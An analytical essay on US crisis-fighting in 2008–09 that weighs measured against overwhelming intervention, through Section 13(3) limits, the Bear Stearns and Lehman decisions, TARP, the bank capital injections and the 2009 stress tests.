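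Geithner reports the same problem in September, when the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the Federal Reserve lent to AIG. Both actions prevented defaults, yet the panic grew. He believes investors lost confidence in other institutions once they saw that firms with some of the best credit ratings needed help. The AIG loan is weak evidence for this because Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt the day before.

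Fear of looking weak can also keep banks from accepting help. Before Bear Stearns failed, the Federal Reserve had made its ordinary loans to banks cheaper and longer, but foreign banks used them most. Most American banks didn't yet need the money badly and worried about how borrowing it would look.

The alarm argument also has a theoretical version. As Krahnke explains, Zwart (2007) showed that IMF support can set off capital flight because of what it signals about a country. But Zwart also argued that a larger loan sends a better signal, because it shows the IMF expects to succeed.

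The best reply to the objection that large interventions cause alarm is that modest ones can too. The bond-lending program of March 2008 was fairly modest, but it showed investors that officials were worried without giving them a guarantee that would have made the worry irrelevant. Setting up a backstop in calm times might avoid the bad signal altogether. Still, if a very large intervention is itself bad news, more force won't always help. In the threshold example, θ has about a 2 percent chance of being negative, in which case the measure makes the run worse and doubling its size doubles the harm.

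### Limits of money and law

Officials can't respond with overwhelming force if they lack the legal power to do so. In early 2008 the Federal Reserve could lend outside the banking system only under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which it had not used since the Great Depression. Circumstances had to be "unusual and exigent", the borrower had to be unable to get credit elsewhere, and the loan had to be adequately secured. The Federal Reserve could not use these loans to supply capital or guarantee a firm's debts. Unlike many other central banks, it also could not buy corporate bonds.

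The condition about credit elsewhere made early action especially hard. In Geithner's view, it came close to requiring officials to wait until a firm was already losing its funding. He and his colleagues decided they could act once conditions had worsened enough that a firm could lose all its funding.

Some Federal Reserve officials wanted to stay closer to the traditional limits, protecting the banks and leaving everything else to Congress and the Treasury. They feared that going further would damage the Federal Reserve's credibility and let politicians put off harder decisions. Geithner shared these concerns and accepted that emergency lending might hide the severity of the problem for a time. Measured steps in general carry the same risk, because a partial measure can make a complete one look less urgent and so delay it.

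Public money is also limited, and a guarantee that exceeds what the state can pay may turn a banking crisis into a government debt crisis, as Ireland's did after 2008. On the legal point, Geithner reasonably replies that governments should create the necessary powers before a crisis. Officials took small steps in early 2008 because they lacked those powers, which isn't evidence that small steps work better.

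In The Week's *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout*, Ryan Cooper attacked the call by Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson for more emergency powers. His main example was the Federal Reserve's dollar loans to foreign central banks. He cited figures from the historian Adam Tooze showing that these loans totaled more than $10 trillion between December 2007 and August 2010, or $4.5 trillion if converted to standard 28-day loans. Cooper accepted that the program may have been worthwhile, but objected that almost nobody outside finance knew about it. He thought officials who had to explain their rescues in public would be less willing to make the public pay for Wall Street's losses.

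The Mercatus Center's *What Not to Do During a Financial Crisis* objects to the same demand from a free-market position. It describes *Stress Test* as partly a lament for the tools the government lacked, and suggests that Geithner would have liked "carte blanche" to save the financial system.

### Were the American rescues necessary?

In *Did Geithner save America from a Second Great Depression?*, the economist Dean Baker (2014) questions whether the rescues prevented a disaster. He separates the bank failures that began the Depression of the 1930s from the decade of high unemployment that followed. He argues that heavy government spending could have ended the unemployment in 1931, as war spending did ten years later. If he is right, letting banks fail in 2008 would have caused a severe slump, but not necessarily a long one.

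His main evidence is Argentina. In December 2001 it defaulted on its debt and broke its currency's link to the dollar. Banks couldn't repay their depositors, and output plunged. By the second half of 2002 the economy was growing quickly, and by the end of 2003 it had recovered the output lost in the crisis.

Argentina is a weak source of reassurance. By Baker's account, its economy took until 2004 to grow larger than it had been in 1998, when its recession began. Baker also concedes that an American collapse would have done far more harm to the rest of the world than Argentina's did. His alternative would have required Congress to approve enormous spending quickly, and Congress was slow to approve the bank rescue. Nor does Baker favor small steps, since he wants the government to act with great force on jobs and spending instead of on the banks.

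Cooper likewise objects mainly to who benefited. He argues that the government could have made banks take losses by moving their bad assets into a separate bank and letting it fail. He also says that officials designed mortgage relief to spread out the banks' losses, while about nine million people lost their homes. Moving bad assets during a panic would have required pricing them when nobody could agree on a price. But a government could give homeowners more and bank creditors less without making its rescue smaller. These criticisms count against the American rescues more than against overwhelming force in general.

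### Learning from each step

Acting in stages lets officials find out how well a measure works before they commit more. In the earlier example, where the run stops when θu reaches 100, officials who spend 200 all at once have an 84 percent chance of success. They could instead spend 50, observe the effect, work out θ and then add only what they need, up to the same total of 200. If the run doesn't grow in the meantime, the chance of success is still 84 percent and the rescue usually costs much less. When θ is 1, for instance, it costs 100 instead of 200.

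But if the run grows while they are learning, so that stopping it now takes an effect of 150, the chance of success falls to 69 percent. Learning has then lowered the chance of success by 15 percentage points. Whether it is worth that reduction depends on how fast the run is growing, how clearly officials can see the effects of their actions and how much damage a failure would do.

Waiting worked well for the Federal Reserve in the late 1990s. In mid-1996 unemployment was lower than officials thought the economy could sustain, and many of them wanted to raise interest rates before inflation rose. At each meeting, Alan Greenspan persuaded them to wait for clearer signs of inflation. The Federal Reserve raised rates only once between then and late 1998, and inflation fell. Powell explains that waiting carried less risk than it once had, because the public had come to expect low inflation. Officials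 do not have that much time when depositors panic.

Geithner and his colleagues nevertheless learned as they went in early 2008. They weighed the danger of doing too much too soon against the danger of falling behind, without knowing how large the losses would be or who would bear them.

The Federal Reserve widened its lending in stages. It lent first to banks and then to a group of about 20 major securities dealers, before offering support to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Later it supported markets in which companies borrowed directly from investors. It also took more risk over time by making longer loans and accepting a wider range of securities as collateral. The loans were attractive in a crisis but expensive in normal conditions, so that borrowers would stop using them when markets recovered. The Federal Reserve did not create general lending programs for insurers or specialist finance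 companies, which it considered less critical.

For a single failing firm, Geithner lists four questions:

- Would its failure seriously damage the core of the financial system?
- Could general lending to other firms contain the damage?
- How weak was the firm compared with similar ones?
- Would a loan against everything it could offer as security prevent a default?

If general lending could contain the damage, his first instinct was to let the firm fail.

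Geithner describes this as feeling one's way. He says most of the programs began before the market or group of firms they supported had completely lost its funding. The programs kept some sound firms supplied with cash but could not replace lost capital. In his judgment, preventing a collapse eventually took guarantees, capital injections, low interest rates and government spending. He also warns that crises tend to start slowly and then accelerate.

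## From Bear Stearns to Lehman: was stronger action possible earlier?

Between March and September 2008, American officials responded to each new emergency with a larger measure than the last, but the crisis grew too large for any of them to contain. This looks like strong evidence against an incremental response, but only if officials could have done more. Geithner says they could not have done more for the firms in most danger, because the law allowed them only to lend.

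### What Section 13(3) allowed

Congress added Section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932, and the Federal Reserve made 123 loans under it in the next four years, totaling $1.5 million. At least five members of its board had to approve, and each loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional reserve bank that made it. The Act did not define that phrase, but *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016) reports that officials took it to rule out any significant risk of loss. The board's top lawyer said, "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid."

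Because of this condition, the Federal Reserve could supply neither capital nor guarantees. Capital is unsecured because it exists to absorb losses. A guarantee matters most when a firm's assets don't cover its debts, and in that case the guarantor has no security for what it pays out. In the earlier example, the Federal Reserve could have lent the bank no more than the 70 its loans were worth, less a safety margin.

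Officials had some freedom in valuing collateral and could use the price an asset would fetch after the recession instead of its price that week. The Federal Reserve Act also did not require a borrower to be solvent, although Congress has since added that requirement.

### The Bear Stearns rescue

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five big independent investment banks. When its lenders pulled back, the Federal Reserve lent it enough money, through JPMorgan, to get from Friday, March 14 to the weekend. Geithner and his colleagues examined its books and concluded that it didn't have enough good assets to secure a loan that would save it, so they needed a buyer.

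JPMorgan was willing to buy Bear Stearns if it could leave $30 billion of the firm's assets with the Federal Reserve. Geithner asked the Treasury to guarantee the Federal Reserve against losses, but Paulson's lawyers found that the Treasury had no power to do so. Officials then examined the assets more closely and judged that they would probably earn a small profit if held through the recession, which allowed officials to treat the Federal Reserve's loan as secured. JPMorgan later raised its offer from $2 to $10 a share and agreed to bear the first $1 billion of any loss.

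The Federal Reserve bore the risk on the other $29 billion. The arrangement was formally a loan, but it also spared JPMorgan from having to hold capital against those assets. Phillip Swagel, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that politicians took some time to realize how much risk the Federal Reserve had accepted.

On March 16 the Federal Reserve also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which lent to the major securities dealers, including the four remaining investment banks. But Bear Stearns kept losing funding and business for weeks, partly because its shareholders had not yet approved the sale. According to Geithner, this stopped only when JPMorgan gave a fully credible guarantee of Bear's debts. Lehman Brothers had access to loans but no guarantee, and its lenders kept losing confidence in it.

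### The plan that the Treasury kept in reserve

In March and April, Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if the crisis got worse. It listed four options: buy the banks' bad assets, insure them, put capital into banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. Outside economists had estimated that American institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. Swagel and Kashkari envisaged a $500 billion fund, which Swagel thought would roughly offset those losses if banks also raised private capital.

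The Treasury didn't ask Congress for the money. Swagel couldn't imagine Congress approving it while the economy was still growing and the tax rebates it had passed in February were only starting to go out. He also couldn't imagine Congress creating such a fund without the Treasury having to use it at once. He thought Congress would act only after Paulson and Bernanke could truthfully say that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

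The spring was also fairly calm. Swagel and many Wall Street economists thought the new lending facility had removed the danger of another sudden collapse. He and his colleagues expected growth to pick up in 2009. The lull after this partial measure made the remaining danger look smaller than it was. That is a problem for supporters of measured steps, who count on officials to learn from the effects of each one.

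Information that might have corrected them was available. *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (Taylor, 2009) examines the gap between three-month Libor, the rate at which banks reported they could borrow from each other without collateral, and the three-month overnight index swap (OIS) rate. The OIS rate reflects where investors expect the Federal Reserve's own rate to be. The gap was about 10 basis points before August 2007, then stayed mostly between 50 and 100 for a year. Taylor, a Stanford economist, and John Williams found that fear of default explained most of its movement. The loans that the Federal Reserve had auctioned to banks since December 2007 had little visible effect on the gap.

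Taylor concluded that officials had treated a problem of bad assets as a shortage of cash. Although he criticizes the rescues, his view here is close to that of Swagel, who says the problem was too little capital, and that of Geithner, who calls lending alone an inadequate defense against panics.

### Paulson's "bazooka"

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had about $5 trillion of liabilities, spread throughout the financial system. Investors had long assumed the government would back the two companies. On July 13, as their share prices fell, Paulson asked Congress for power to lend to them and to buy their debt and shares, limited only by the ceiling on the national debt. He told a congressional hearing that he wanted a "bazooka". Swagel explains that the Treasury hoped a show of support would calm investors and make a bailout unnecessary. Congress passed the law giving the Treasury this power on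 July 30.

The Treasury had to use its new powers less than six weeks later. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could still borrow, but the spread on Fannie Mae's five-year debt rose from about 65 basis points in early June to 94 on September 5. Their shares kept falling. In August Morgan Stanley examined their accounts for the Treasury and found both companies deeply insolvent. On September 7 the government announced that it was taking control of them and committed up to $100 billion in capital to each.

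Advocates of overwhelming force can argue that the July promise was too vague. Investors knew what the Treasury was now allowed to do but not what it would do. Paulson drew this lesson on September 17, when he told his staff that their next actions should be "decisive and overwhelming" because the July announcement had left matters unresolved.

The insolvency better explains the cost. Like the bank with loans worth 70, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were short of capital, and no promise could have supplied it for free. The July law may still have helped prevent a run, since creditors kept lending. A clearer commitment might have lowered the companies' borrowing costs, but taxpayers would still have had to cover the losses.

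### Lehman's last weekend

In early 2008 Lehman's reported assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so a fall of roughly 3 percent in their value would have wiped out the equity. Lehman could not raise enough new capital over the summer. On September 10 it announced a plan to move $30 billion of its riskiest assets into a separate company, but investors would not pay anything close to Lehman's valuation of them. By Friday, September 12, it had almost no cash.

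That day Paulson and Geithner summoned the heads of 12 banks to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to the FCIC, the official commission of inquiry into the crisis, experts from the big banks could not agree on whether Lehman was solvent. Bank of America thought $60 billion to $70 billion of Lehman's assets were worth much less than Lehman claimed. It bought Merrill Lynch, another investment bank, instead of Lehman.

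The British bank Barclays remained interested, provided it could leave behind assets that Lehman valued at about $50 billion. The other banks tentatively agreed to finance those assets. But someone also had to guarantee Lehman's trading for the 30 to 60 days before Barclays' shareholders could vote on the purchase. British regulators refused to let Barclays give the guarantee without a vote. Barclays asked the Federal Reserve to give it instead, but the Fed's lawyers said that the Fed had no such power. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning.

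On Tuesday the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to AIG, an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. Geithner and his colleagues believed AIG's insurance businesses were valuable enough to secure the loan. AIG paid a penalty rate and gave up a 79.9 percent stake. The loan prevented a default but was too small to stabilize the company, and the government's total commitment eventually reached $185 billion, including capital from the Treasury. In 2009 Swagel called AIG a "black hole for taxpayer money". By Geithner's later count, taxpayers made a $23 billion profit.

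### Did Lehman have enough collateral?

Bernanke has given two explanations for letting Lehman fail. On September 23, 2008, he told Congress that the government had declined to commit public money and that investors had time to prepare. On October 7, he said that Lehman had lacked the collateral for the loan it needed, so the loan would have been illegal. He later said he regretted the first statement because it had misled people into thinking a rescue was possible.

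Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, rejected the second explanation after reviewing the evidence that official investigators had collected. At the end of August, Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion, leaving equity of $28 billion. Ball puts the questionable assets, mostly real estate and private companies, at about $60 billion. Other financial firms thought Lehman had overvalued them by $15 billion to $30 billion. Subtracting that leaves equity of between −$2 billion and +$13 billion.

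Geithner gives similar figures for the same assets. He writes that a group of bankers estimated that weekend that Lehman had overvalued $58 billion of real estate by almost half, or up to $29 billion. He adds that the bankers had a motive to exaggerate, because they might have had to take on some of the assets.

Ball then considers the worst possible run, in which everyone who could withdraw money from Lehman did so and Lehman could sell nothing. Lehman would have to repay all its liabilities, about $570 billion by his estimate, except $115 billion of unsecured debt that was not due for at least a year. The Federal Reserve would have to lend it the remaining $455 billion. Once those creditors were repaid, Lehman could pledge all its assets to the Fed, which Ball also values at about $570 billion.

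On this reasoning, the loan is fully covered as long as Lehman's debts exceeded its assets by less than $115 billion, because the long-term creditors would bear the first losses. Lehman could therefore have been insolvent and still have had enough collateral. Estimates of its net worth vary widely. Geithner lists several, including one by advisers to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner and one by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Cline and Gagnon (2013) give the most pessimistic estimate in *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives*, judging that Lehman was probably deeply insolvent while the firms the government rescued were arguably solvent.

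| Source of estimate | Lehman's net worth ($ billion) | Collateral left over after a $455 billion loan ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman's accounts | +28 | 143 |
| Ball | −2 to +13 | 113 to 128 |
| FDIC | −5 | 110 |
| Bankruptcy examiner's advisers | −35 | 80 |
| Cline and Gagnon | −200 to −100 | −85 to 15 |

The last column applies Ball's method to each estimate. Only Cline and Gagnon's range includes a shortfall. Although they wrote three years before Ball, their figures are the strongest evidence against his conclusion.

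The table favors Ball's case in one respect, because it assumes that Lehman's assets would have held their value during the run. Geithner doubts that they would have. He expected the Federal Reserve to end up owning the remains of a ruined business, which it could not reliably value and which other creditors would also claim. If the estimate of −$35 billion is right, a further 15 percent fall in the value of the assets would have eliminated the margin.

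Ball thinks Lehman would in practice have needed much less, about $88 billion, to keep going for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the dealer lending facility accepted. But the Federal Reserve refused to let Lehman's London dealer borrow from it, and let the New York dealer pledge only assets it held on Friday, September 12. From September 21, the Fed let the London dealers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch use the facility.

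Ball also found no sign that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate before they let it fail. When the commission of inquiry asked Bernanke how large the collateral shortfall was, he didn't give a figure. The New York Fed's top lawyer testified that nobody had seriously considered a loan to Lehman's parent company. According to the New York Review of Books, some New York Fed staff told the New York Times that they had believed a rescue was legal, but that their assessment never reached top officials.

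*The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, Money and Banking's reply to Ball, questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether officials could lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. The second objection is the weakest, since Ball and Geithner agree that the Federal Reserve Act had no solvency test in 2008.

The third is harder to answer. Ball argues that a loan would have bought time for Barclays' shareholders to vote or, failing that, for Lehman to wind down over about six months. Geithner replies that Lehman had already had six months to find a buyer, and that Bear Stearns kept losing business even after it found one. A loan of $88 billion would have been a measured step, and creditors might have used it to withdraw their money.

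Ball's legal argument is stronger than the officials'. Officials who were sure that the collateral fell short should have been able to say by how much. His claim that a loan would have led to a less damaging outcome is plausible but much less certain.

### What set off the panic?

Whether saving Lehman would have mattered depends on what its failure caused. Zingales and Cochrane (2009), in *Lehman and the Financial Crisis*, blame the panic on Paulson and Bernanke's request to Congress for $700 billion. They point out that the Libor–OIS spread rose by only 18 basis points on the day Lehman failed, but by more than 60 between September 23 and 25, when the two men were testifying. The cost of insuring bank debt against default was no higher on September 22 than on September 12, and the S&P 500 closed higher on September 19 than a week earlier.

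Taylor interprets the same spread the same way. It climbed for three weeks after the testimony, to about 3.5 percentage points. He suggests the public had learned that conditions were worse than it had thought and that the government had no clear plan. The draft law was two and a half pages long and hardly restricted how the Treasury could use the money.

Critics of this account first question its use of Libor, which came from a survey of banks. Robb (2009), in *Why the Lehman failure did change everything*, says that banks were not making three-month loans to each other that week, so the survey showed very little. Robb, who runs an investment firm, prefers Treasury bill yields, which came from actual trades. The three-month yield fell from 1.47 percent on September 12 to 0.04 percent on September 17, as investors rushed into Treasury bills for safety.

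Ferguson and Johnson (2010), in *The God that Failed*, found that Libor rates for very short loans rose sharply above the longer ones right after the bankruptcy. Securities dealers had borrowed nothing from the Federal Reserve's facility the week before, but they owed $59 billion by September 17. Ferguson and Johnson attribute the brief recovery in share prices and default insurance to the AIG rescue and to a ban on betting against financial shares. On their reading, government intervention partly produced the calm that Zingales and Cochrane observed.

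Lehman's failure was also directly linked to the run on money market funds. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, and on September 16 it announced that its shares were worth less than the $1 investors expected. Swagel reports that investors withdrew about $200 billion from such funds between September 5 and 19, more than 7 percent of the funds' assets. The overnight rate on asset-backed commercial paper, a common type of corporate borrowing, rose from 2.4 percent on September 12 to 5.7 percent on September 17.

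The run was already under way when Paulson and Bernanke first asked congressional leaders for the money on the evening of September 18, so their request cannot have caused it. But the request may have made the panic worse. Swagel, who helped prepare the rescue plan, thinks the way officials proposed it must have contributed to the fall in spending that followed.

Taylor called his findings preliminary, and daily prices can add little more to the argument because so many events came close together. A jump on a given day shows that news arrived, but not which news, and Lehman's failure, the rescue of AIG and the run on money funds all came within about two days. The later rise in the spread has just as many possible causes. Regulators seized the bank Washington Mutual on September 25, and on September 29 its larger rival Wachovia was sold in a hurry and the House of Representatives rejected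 the bank rescue bill. Lehman's clients were also still learning that they could not get their money out of its London office.

Geithner takes a third position, that Lehman's failure was more a symptom than a cause. AIG, Merrill Lynch, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac all nearly collapsed at about the same time, and not because of Lehman. Zingales and Cochrane also think the other failures would have happened anyway. If so, saving Lehman would have removed one source of panic but not the losses.

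Robb and Taylor disagree about Lehman, but both criticize the government's inconsistency. It protected Bear Stearns' creditors in March 2008, didn't protect Lehman's in September, and protected AIG's a day later. Robb argues that Lehman's failure did so much damage because earlier rescues had led people to expect another. He leaves open whether the failure would have mattered if the government had never rescued anyone. In July, before Lehman failed, Taylor had urged officials to publish rules for deciding which firms they would help.

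### Was stronger action unavailable or withheld?

On capital, Geithner is right that officials lacked the power to act earlier. Nobody in the government could legally put capital into an investment bank before October 2008. When economists say that officials should have forced banks to do something, Swagel tells them to cite the law that would have allowed it.

It is less clear that Congress would have refused to give officials more legal authority. It passed the law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 17 days, well before either company collapsed. But those companies already had an implicit government guarantee, and the House rejected the general rescue fund two weeks after Lehman failed. It approved the fund only after the S&P 500 had fallen almost 9 percent in a day. Swagel was probably right that Congress would not have approved a $500 billion fund in April, but the Treasury never asked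 for one.

Officials may also have had more power to give guarantees than they used. Geithner notes that the FDIC could already guarantee the debts of a bank holding company, the parent company of a bank, in a severe crisis. Lehman asked to become one late in the summer, but the Federal Reserve declined, arguing that the new status would look like protection without providing any. On September 21 it granted the same status to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, on condition that they raise private capital. In Geithner's account, both stayed close to failure until they received public capital and FDIC guarantees on new debt. Of these two measures, only the public capital required a new law. It is unclear, though, whether regulators would have agreed to guarantee the debts of a firm as weak as Lehman.

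A secured loan to Lehman is the clearest case of help that officials could have given but did not. Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision not to lend, although the Federal Reserve had the legal authority, and that criticism of the earlier rescues influenced him. "I can't be Mr. Bailout," Paulson said. Ball also believes that neither Paulson nor the Federal Reserve foresaw how much damage the bankruptcy would do. New emergency powers would not have made Paulson less sensitive to criticism or helped officials foresee the damage.

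Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* puts the mistake earlier. It argues that if a vital firm is nearing the point where the central bank could not support it, the authorities must close or restructure it immediately. By that standard, they should have acted on Lehman in the spring or summer. But the government had no procedure for winding down an investment bank, and pressing Lehman to raise capital or find a buyer had not worked.

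These six months are therefore weaker evidence against an incremental response than they first appear. Someone who chooses small steps to learn from them keeps larger measures in reserve. In 2008 officials mostly took the largest step they believed the law allowed, and had little to fall back on when it failed. Swagel thinks that if they had continued this way after Lehman, supporting money markets and commercial paper without the $700 billion fund, credit would probably have seized up anyway, perhaps sooner, because losses at other institutions were still growing.

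## What ended the American panic in 2008 and 2009

After the House rejected the $700 billion rescue bill on September 29, 2008, Congress passed a revised version on October 3. The new law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). At first the Treasury could draw only half the money. The law didn't calm investors, and over the following week American shares fell 18 percent.

### From buying assets to buying shares

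Most of the debate in Congress was about buying banks' bad mortgage assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)* (2011). Buying them required finding a price. Clark, Kabaker and Sachs, who worked on the rescue at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 2* (2018) that this problem stumped officials in the Bush administration and then in Obama's.

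The law also let the Treasury buy shares in banks, because it defined a "troubled asset" to include any financial instrument that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought it necessary to buy for financial stability. Ten months later, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) found that TARP still had not bought any of the banks' own troubled assets.

Over the weekend of October 11, Britain announced that it would put capital into its banks and guarantee their new debt. On Monday, October 13, Paulson called the heads of nine large American banks to Washington and told them the government would invest $125 billion in their companies. It would buy preferred shares, which carried no vote and paid a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. The Treasury also received warrants, or rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price.

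The nine banks held about three quarters of the assets of American-owned banks. Paulson pressed all of them to take the money so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak. But this protection depended on some concealment. SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the program's watchdog, found that the government had described the program as one for healthy banks while senior officials had serious concerns about some of the nine. SIGTARP advised officials to describe such programs more accurately in future.

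At the same time, the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, announced that it would guarantee, for three years, unsecured debt that banks issued before the end of June 2009. Each bank could issue guaranteed debt worth up to 125 percent of what it had to refinance by then. A bank that was losing lenders could now replace them with lenders who faced no risk of default.

### What the October package gained and cost

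In *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2009) estimated how much the package was worth to the banks. They valued the banks' debt as well as their shares, since a rescue may mostly help a bank's creditors. For the debt, they used the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default. The price of a swap rises with the risk of default, so a fall in the price means that the debt has become more valuable.

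They measured how the value of the banks' shares, debts and other obligations changed between Friday, October 10, and Tuesday, October 14. Because markets around the world moved sharply over those days, they subtracted the change at GE Capital, the largest finance company that was not a bank, and credited the rest to the package. By this measure, the package added $131 billion in value. Holders of existing debt received $119 billion of that, while ordinary shareholders lost slightly.

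Veronesi and Zingales valued what the Treasury got for its $125 billion at $89 billion to $112 billion, so the subsidy was $13 billion to $36 billion. They valued the debt guarantee at another $11 billion, which brought the total cost to between $25 billion and $47 billion. The net gain was therefore $84 billion to $107 billion.

They also tested whether the package had stopped a run. Insurance prices for different periods reveal P(1), the chance that a bank defaults within a year, and P(2), the chance that it defaults in the second year if it survives the first. Normally P(2) is larger, because more can go wrong with time. In a run the immediate danger is greater, so the difference

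R = P(1) − P(2)

becomes positive. If a bank has an 8 percent chance of failing this year but only a 3 percent chance next year if it survives, R is 5 percentage points. On October 10, R was positive for Citigroup, Wachovia and the three remaining investment banks. The higher a bank's R, the more it gained from the package, with a correlation of 96 percent. JPMorgan, which was not facing a run, lost value.

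This is the best evidence that the October package did more than move money from taxpayers to banks, but it is fragile. The correlation is based on eight banks. Subtracting the change at GE Capital removes any benefit the package brought to companies outside banking, but leaves in any effect the British announcement had only on banks. In a December 2008 draft, Veronesi and Zingales (2008) had estimated the gain at $109 billion and the cost at $112 billion to $135 billion. By that estimate, the package created no net value.

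They also calculated that making creditors exchange some of their debt for shares would have cost taxpayers less, though they judged the actual plan a reasonable compromise. In Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift*, Zingales called the terms "very friendly to banks" and said the plan's success would strengthen the belief that banks are too big to fail. Clark and colleagues reply that forced losses could have started new runs. At many big banks, short-term lenders and trading partners ranked equally with the holders of the long-term debt that would have taken the losses, and they could have left other banks for fear of the same treatment.

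The Congressional Budget Office put TARP's net cost at $31 billion in its last accounts of the program, published after the Treasury recovered its final investment in September 2023 (CBO 2024).

| Use of the money | Paid out ($ billion) | Net cost or gain (−) ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in about 700 banks | 205 | −16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | −8 |
| AIG | 68 | 15 |
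| Car industry | 80 | 12 |
| Joint investments with private funds and similar programs | 19 | −3 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | 31 |
| Total, including a small program for community lenders | 444 | 31 |

The AIG figure covers only TARP's part of that rescue, while the $23 billion profit Geithner cites covers all of it. Most of the money for homeowners was in grants. The banks as a group returned more than they received.

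That profit is consistent with Veronesi and Zingales's finding of a subsidy. In October 2008 the Treasury paid $125 billion for investments that were worth less at the time because the banks might fail. It profited because they survived. As late as February 2010, CBO still expected TARP to cost $109 billion (*The Troubled Asset Relief Program*, 2010). CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) attributes TARP's low cost partly to the support that other federal programs and the Federal Reserve were giving the same institutions.

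### The second round of rescues

Six weeks after the October package, Citigroup needed help again. On November 24 the government announced another $20 billion of capital and agreed to share losses on a pool of about $300 billion of the bank's assets. Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses, and the government would bear about 90 percent of any beyond that. The Treasury would cover the first $5 billion of the government's share, the FDIC the next $10 billion, and the Federal Reserve the rest. Losses on the pool never exceeded Citigroup's initial portion, so the government paid nothing for them.

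The government next supported Bank of America, which had agreed in September to buy Merrill Lynch. In December, as Merrill's losses grew, the bank told officials that it might withdraw. They argued that this could destabilize both firms and the wider market. Bank of America completed the purchase, and on January 16, 2009, the government announced $20 billion of capital for it and protection against losses on $118 billion of assets.

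Clark and colleagues give several reasons why the October package was not enough. The economy was shrinking at an annual rate of 8 percent, so the banks' expected losses kept growing. Investors also doubted the quality of the new capital. They expected banks to repay it quickly, because its dividend rose after five years and it came with limits on executive pay, so it began to look more like a loan than a cushion against losses. Talk of nationalization during the presidential transition frightened investors further.

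In late 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York privately projected that banks could be short by $290 billion if the economy worsened, and by $684 billion in an extreme case. These rough loss estimates did not fully account for the banks' earnings. The new administration had $250 billion to $300 billion of TARP money left for the financial system, and later only about $100 billion. Its officials feared that investors would conclude the government had run out of money to rescue banks.

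### How the stress tests worked

On February 10, 2009, Geithner, by then Treasury secretary, and the bank regulators announced a plan to test how much capital the largest banks needed and to make sure they got it. The tests covered the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held over two thirds of the banking system's assets.

1. **The scenario.** The Federal Reserve described a recession worse than forecasters expected. National output would fall 3.3 percent in 2009, unemployment would average 10.3 percent in 2010, and house prices would drop 22 percent in the first year and 7 percent in the second.
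2. **The losses.** Each bank estimated what it would lose in that recession. Supervisors didn't trust these figures, so they drew up their own range for each type of loan and made banks justify anything outside it. They could also see whether two banks had assigned different losses to similar loans. Five banks with large trading businesses had to add the effects of a sudden market collapse.
3. **The earnings.** Banks would still earn money during a recession, and many private analysts had ignored this. But together the banks predicted higher earnings than they had ever achieved over a period of that length. Supervisors told them not to assume more than they had earned in 2008 without strong evidence.
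4. **The capital gap.** After the losses, each bank had to have common equity (capital from ordinary shares and retained profits) of at least 4 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. The regulators stated any gap in dollars.
5. **The commitment.** A bank with a gap had six months to raise the money privately. If it failed, the Treasury would supply the capital.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 of risk-weighted assets and $60 of common equity. In the stress test's adverse scenario, it loses $70 and earns $30, which leaves it with $20 of equity. It needs $40, or 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, so it must raise $20. Because regulators stated the gap in dollars, the bank could not close it by shrinking. If they had asked only for a 4 percent ratio, the bank could have cut its assets to $500, and the economy would have lost much of the bank's lending.

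The Treasury set no limit on the capital it would provide, and it fixed the price in advance, slightly below each bank's share price on February 9. Private investors therefore knew roughly the worst terms on which the government might buy shares alongside them, and they no longer had to fear that it would wipe them out a month after they invested.

Regulators published the results on May 7. They estimated losses of $600 billion across the 19 banks. The estimated loss rate on loans was about 9 percent, higher than in the Great Depression. Brookings lists how much each bank still had to raise.

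| Bank | Capital still to raise ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 5.5 |
| Regions Financial | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 1.1 |
| PNC | 0.6 |
| Nine others, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs | 0 |
| Total | 74.6 |

The total need was much larger than $74.6 billion. Clark and colleagues put it at $178 billion, excluding GMAC, a car lender that the government dealt with in its rescue of the car industry. First-quarter earnings and exchanges of preferred shares for common ones accounted for most of the difference. Citigroup's gap would have been about $64 billion without an exchange worth $58.1 billion.

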